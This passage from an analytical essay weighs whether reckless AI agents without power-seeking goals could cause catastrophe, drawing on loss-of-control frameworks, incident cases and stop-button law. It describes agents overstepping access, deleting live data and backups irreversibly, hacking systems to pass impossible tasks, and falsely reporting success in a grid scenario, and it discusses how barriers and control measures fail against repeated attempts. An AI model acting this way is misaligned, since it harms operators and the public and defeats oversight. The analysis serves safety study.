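| Authority granted | Access to the mailbox | Disputed: may or may not have included the key | A closed workspace, a target program and a shared package service |
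| Authority reached | The same mailbox | The production database and its backups | Other agents, the internet, and parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems |
| Why the agents acted | Possibly a lost instruction | Unclear, with little sign of power-seeking | Mainly to learn how to get a pass on impossible tasks |
| What ended it | Something other than the stop messages | The deletion was complete in about nine seconds | Most agents stopped on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
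| Harm | Deleted email | Deleted database and backups | Stolen code, credentials and private data, and servers to rebuild |

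## Could recklessness without power-seeking cause a catastrophe?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left two companies with servers to clean up, and the agent at PocketOS destroyed a single firm's data. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for such events. A *deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard to contain, though people eventually manage it. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

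They draw the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the threshold is that figure adjusted for inflation. The deletion by Replit's agent and Operator's purchase of eggs both count as deviations. Knight Capital's router, which was far simpler than any AI agent, lost about a third of the $1.4 billion threshold in 45 minutes.

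Stix and colleagues rate events by severity and persistence. Persistence has two parts: how hard it is to keep the system from doing further harm, and how hard it is to interrupt harm already under way. A reckless agent scores low on the first part because people can switch it off, but it can still score high on the second. For example, anyone could unplug the faulty float switch at the dam, but that wouldn't stop the water already flowing toward the town.

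The paper's chart can't show a disaster that is severe but over in seconds. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature, using the same estimate of economic cost for severity and for persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both. Such disasters are the kind a reckless agent is most likely to cause, and the paper lists them as a topic for future work.

### Four things that make a mistake catastrophic

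Suppose $n$ copies of an agent make the same mistake, each doing damage at a rate $r$. People take a time $\tau$ to stop them and can later repair a share $\rho$ of the damage. The lasting damage is

$$H = n\,r\,\tau\,(1-\rho).$$

Control over something important raises $r$. Harm that outpaces human response makes $\tau$ too long, and harm that nobody can undo brings $\rho$ down to zero. The last condition is a large $n$, the same error across many copies. With invented figures, the time available before the damage reaches $1.4 billion is:

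| Copies | Damage per copy | Share repairable | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million a minute | 90% | 9.7 days |
| 1,000 | $1 million a minute | 90% | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | $1 million a minute | none | 84 seconds |

Because the factors multiply, a catastrophe doesn't need all four conditions. One agent with modest powers would suffice if nobody noticed it for long enough. The formula is based on damage building up steadily, so it underestimates the worst cases. A single command to open a floodgate does its damage however quickly someone reacts.

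Stix and colleagues look for similar features in what they call high-stakes deployments, where a malfunction would have severe effects and where complexity and lack of time make the malfunction likely to spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research.

The number of copies matters most when they fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each run a small power station that supplies 0.1% of a country's electricity, and each agent wrongly disconnects its station on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about one station disconnects on an average day, and the grid's reserves cover the loss. If a shared flaw makes all the agents err on the same day, the average is still one station a day, but all 1,000 stations disconnect together on one day in 1,000.

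The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model or using the same tools could fail together in this way, though it found little evidence of this from deployed systems. Repeated runs in AuthorizationBench are a reason to take the warning seriously, because an agent that overstepped once on a task tended to do so again when it repeated it.

### A scenario and its precedents

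Suppose several hundred electricity companies use agents that all run on one model to maintain the computers that control their networks. A supplier issues an urgent update that needs more disk space than the machines have. The agents find a login for the recovery system, delete the saved settings to make room, install the update and report success. When the control computers restart, they have no settings to load. Staff can no longer see or direct large parts of their networks, and restoring power by hand takes weeks.

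None of the agents wants anything except an installed update, and all of them would stop if told to.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Companies give agents broad access to important systems | Yes. Amazon's Kiro had an engineer's permissions when it took a cloud service offline |
| Agents use access that nobody meant them to have | Yes, in the attack on Hugging Face |
| An agent deletes both a live system and the copies needed to restore it | Yes, at PocketOS |
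| Agents at many companies make the same mistake within minutes | Only in part. Slammer hit tens of thousands of machines that fast, but it was a worm |
| A large area loses power for weeks and people die | None of the cases described here |

Most of the doubt is about the last two steps. Companies have different machines, files and instructions, so some agents would find no login, and others would find spare space elsewhere. A company that keeps its control computers on a separate network, or its saved settings on an offline disk, would avoid the worst damage. The scenario requires many companies to have made the same avoidable choices, which is more likely if they all bought the same product and followed the same installation guide.

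### The case that the harm stays limited

A reckless agent doesn't wait for the operators to be distracted, regain access they have revoked, or plan for their next move. Its harm therefore stops growing when someone intervenes, at time $\tau$, whereas a power-seeking agent tries to increase $\tau$.

Fictional AI disasters are so bad in large part because the AI resists people's efforts to stop it. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The disruption would end much sooner if the AI did not resist.

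A reckless agent also doesn't choose its targets to cause the most harm. An agent that wanted a blackout to last would destroy the settings that are hardest to rebuild, at the coldest time of year. One that only needs disk space deletes whatever is large, which may well be something the company doesn't need.

The case that power-seeking matters is strongest for human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. A power-seeker is one possible explanation, because it could work against all three. A reckless agent has no reason to do that, so it would have to cause all three failures by accident. Gradual loss of human influence is another route to a permanent catastrophe, but it depends on how much people delegate over many years,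 and a single reckless act wouldn't cause it.

The case is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because it assumes that somebody will promptly stop a system that doesn't resist. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, describes an accident at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator couldn't resist being stopped, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

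Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Some of these must have been over before anyone could act, and the classification is limited by the quality of the models and the public reports. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly a technical means of stopping the system in incidents involving agents, and mostly the authority to stop it in cases of economic and informational harm.

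The July attack also shows that reckless agents can be hard to trace even when they aren't hiding from people. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

### Why authority tends to follow capability

Giving agents little authority would keep the harm small, but people give agents authority because the agents are capable. A company may well ask a program to maintain a power station if it reads circuit diagrams better than the company's engineers do.

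Suppose a company gains $b$ by giving an agent a task, and that with probability $p$ the agent makes a disastrous mistake costing $L$. On average the company comes out ahead as long as

$$L < \frac{b}{p}.$$

If the gain is $1 a task and the agent causes one disaster in 10,000 tasks, the company should accept a worst case of up to $10,000. If a better agent causes one disaster in ten million tasks, the acceptable worst case is $10 million. A company that follows this rule will let the potential damage grow in proportion to the agent's reliability. Its expected loss per task never exceeds $1, so the increase in potential damage doesn't show up in its accounts.

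The limit is looser still if others bear most of the cost. A company that pays for only a tenth of the damage would accept a disaster costing $100 million in total, since its own share would be $10 million.

A small $p$ is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent causes fewer than one disaster in ten million tasks, a company would need to see about 30 million tasks without one. Few companies could run that many tests, so most would learn the rate by using the agent. A mistaken estimate matters more as the stakes rise. If the true rate were one in 100,000, an agent trusted with $10 million would lose an average of $100 a task.

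Hägele and colleagues also say that people trust AI systems with more consequential tasks as the systems improve, and they expect this to lead to something like industrial accidents. They don't measure this link between capability and trust, though. Their experiments concern inconsistent mistakes, so the results support a forecast about erratic agents better than one about agents that consistently cut corners. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments towards wider access and higher stakes, even if they begin cautiously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names similar pressures, including the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage.

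Greater capability can also lead to tighter limits. In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to *The Law of Stop*, only a small group of security and infrastructure organisations received the version with some safeguards lifted. These limits were meant to prevent misuse, and a company worried about misuse may still trust the same model with its own servers. But the limits show that capability and authority don't have to rise together. Authority can also rise alone, as when Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer without making the software better at judging when to move it.

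### One severe act in ten million tasks

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose agents commit one severe act in every ten million tasks, and people give them a million tasks a day. They would then commit one about every ten days. If use grew to 100 million tasks a day and the agents didn't improve, they would commit ten a day. Reliability has to improve as fast as use grows just to keep the number of incidents steady.

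The total harm also depends on how bad each act is. If every agent can reach only one small company's records, each act might cost $100,000, for a total of about $3.7 million a year. Suppose instead that in 1% of the acts, the agent can reach something many people depend on, and each of those acts costs $1 billion. They would occur about once every 2.7 years and account for 99% of the average cost.

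Halving the error rate would halve the harm. Keeping agents away from the shared systems would prevent nearly all of the harm but only one incident in a hundred, so judging safety by the number of incidents would greatly understate the benefit.

The real rate is unknown. The incident collections discussed earlier count failures but not tasks, and they miss many failures. One in ten million could be far too high or far too low for the agents now in use.

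### Where different writers locate the danger

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats power-seeking as the core of the argument for existential risk from misaligned AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes when an AI would seek power. The agent must make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve taking power. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. Taking power must also look better to the agent than its best alternative.

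He explains the last condition with an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company. One way to write her choice is to let $q$ be her chance of success, $A$ the value she places on the money, $I$ her reluctance to do what the theft requires, $F$ how much she dreads failing, and $S$ her satisfaction with her present job. She steals if

$$q(A - I) - (1-q)F > S.$$

With invented values of $A = 10$, $I = 4$, $F = 6$ and $S = 1$, she stays honest at a 50% chance of success, because the left side is 0. At 95% the left side is 5.4, so she steals. Carlsmith regards the classic argument for AI takeover as a version of this second case, in which the AI is so powerful that it barely has to consider failure. He thinks it is much less clear that the condition would hold for weaker systems.

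A reckless agent can satisfy many of these conditions. It plans, it cares about an outcome, and it may see that extra access would help. But its task ends before lasting power would be useful, so Carlsmith's argument gives no reason to expect a takeover from it. The argument also gives no reason to think the agent is safe, because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* focuses on power-seeking and sets aside other kinds of misalignment.

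An opposing view is that capability alone can be enough to cause a catastrophe, because people can supply the planning that the AI lacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own and served those of the people who built and aimed it. A state or criminal group could use a capable AI system the same way, possibly long before AI systems can plan a takeover themselves.

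This is a good argument that catastrophe doesn't require a power-seeking machine. It is less useful for showing that recklessness could cause one, because it makes the machine's users persistent and ambitious instead. They would hide, adapt and try again, which a reckless agent wouldn't do. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* is closer to the reckless case because it locates the danger in machines that do what people ask, at scale. Its main example, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fits poorly, since HAL also kills to avoid being disconnected.

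Stix and colleagues cover accidents more directly. They argue that loss of control needs a trigger, which can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an unforeseen fault in a system whose goals are fine. Reckless agents probably count as misaligned in this scheme, because they give less weight to limits than their operators intended. Stix and colleagues also argue that malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and that once capable systems have enough access to cause a disaster, one will almost certainly happen eventually.

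The conclusion depends heavily on the words "in the end". If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 69 years. At 0.01% a year, that takes about 6,900 years. Either rate makes a disaster almost certain eventually, but the two rates would justify very different policies. The paper doesn't estimate the rate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control. A system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named only the first two as key requirements. Adding the third puts more emphasis on what people connect a system to, which they can change without waiting for better science.

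The report, though, counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A blackout would not qualify, no matter how many people it killed, if the agents that caused it stopped as soon as someone told them to. The report discusses such failures separately, under reliability. Its requirements are therefore evidence that loss of control needs a harmful propensity, but not that a catastrophe does.

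The report also judged in February that AI systems were not yet capable enough for loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. The July attack, in which agents worked around obstacles for days, weakens that reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still describes current capabilities as insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

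### What a limit has to withstand

When a faulty program repeats a fixed loop, a limit on its outputs works no matter what has gone wrong inside it, as long as the limit applies to the total output and something outside the program enforces it.

For a capable agent, the limit must also cover what the agent could find. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires each resource, and then considering every action the resource could allow. An agent that can read a mailbox, for example, can also get into any account that sends password-reset links there. Nobody can list everything a capable agent might discover, as the previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service showed. Operators can first let an equally capable agent search a copy of the system, but removing a connection is safer than forbidding its use. For a few purposes, such as direct control of nuclear weapons,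 Stix and colleagues would refuse to deploy AI whatever the benefits.

A limit on a power-seeker has to hold against sustained effort. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An agent that tries three times before its task ends has a 0.3% chance of getting through, while one that tries 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed.

Large numbers of reckless agents can put similar pressure on a barrier even if none of them is determined. If people give agents a million tasks a day, and one task in a thousand brings an agent up against this barrier, agents will encounter it a thousand times a day and breach it about three times. These agents won't coordinate or build on one another's success unless they leave something behind, such as a copied key. But a barrier that is good enough for one reckless agent may still be inadequate when an industry runs millions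 of them.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of making agents safe, shaping what they want and shaping what they can do, and observes that societies use both to prevent crime. Training a reckless agent to respect limits makes severe acts rarer, while restricting its options makes them less severe. In the illustration above, restricting options did far more good.

### How engineers and lawyers place limits

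Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries have a method for deciding where to set limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. In this method, safety means keeping a system within bounds called safety constraints. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for unsafe commands and why someone or something might issue them.

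In the electricity scenario, the loss is a long blackout. The dangerous state is having both the control computers and the saved settings out of action, so a sensible constraint is that no single login can change both. The analyst would then look at each part of the loop. The agent might believe the saved settings are spare files, the delete command might have no delay, and the system might confirm a successful update without checking whether the settings still exist.

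Every component in this example works as designed. The login permits deletion, the update installs, and the agent completes its task, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. Barrett and colleagues chose their method partly because it also catches hazards caused by interactions between working parts. However, they developed it for a simple loop with one controller and have not yet extended it to groups of AI agents or systems in which nobody is clearly in charge. Such systems would include hundreds of companies running the same agent with no one responsible for all of them.

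Lawyers have to settle who may use a stop button and on what evidence. *The Law of Stop* found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of the 40 AI laws and other governance instruments it surveyed. None fully explained how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may start again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

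Shutting off an AI system all at once can be very disruptive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. People will hesitate to press a button that stops everything, and a company whose control systems depend on an agent might cause the blackout it fears by switching the agent off abruptly. Chemical plants face a similar problem, so they shut down in a planned order.

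Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to halt an agent at every point where someone could do so, emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence they need. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For an electricity company, that could mean keeping an offline copy of its settings and enough staff who can run the network by hand.
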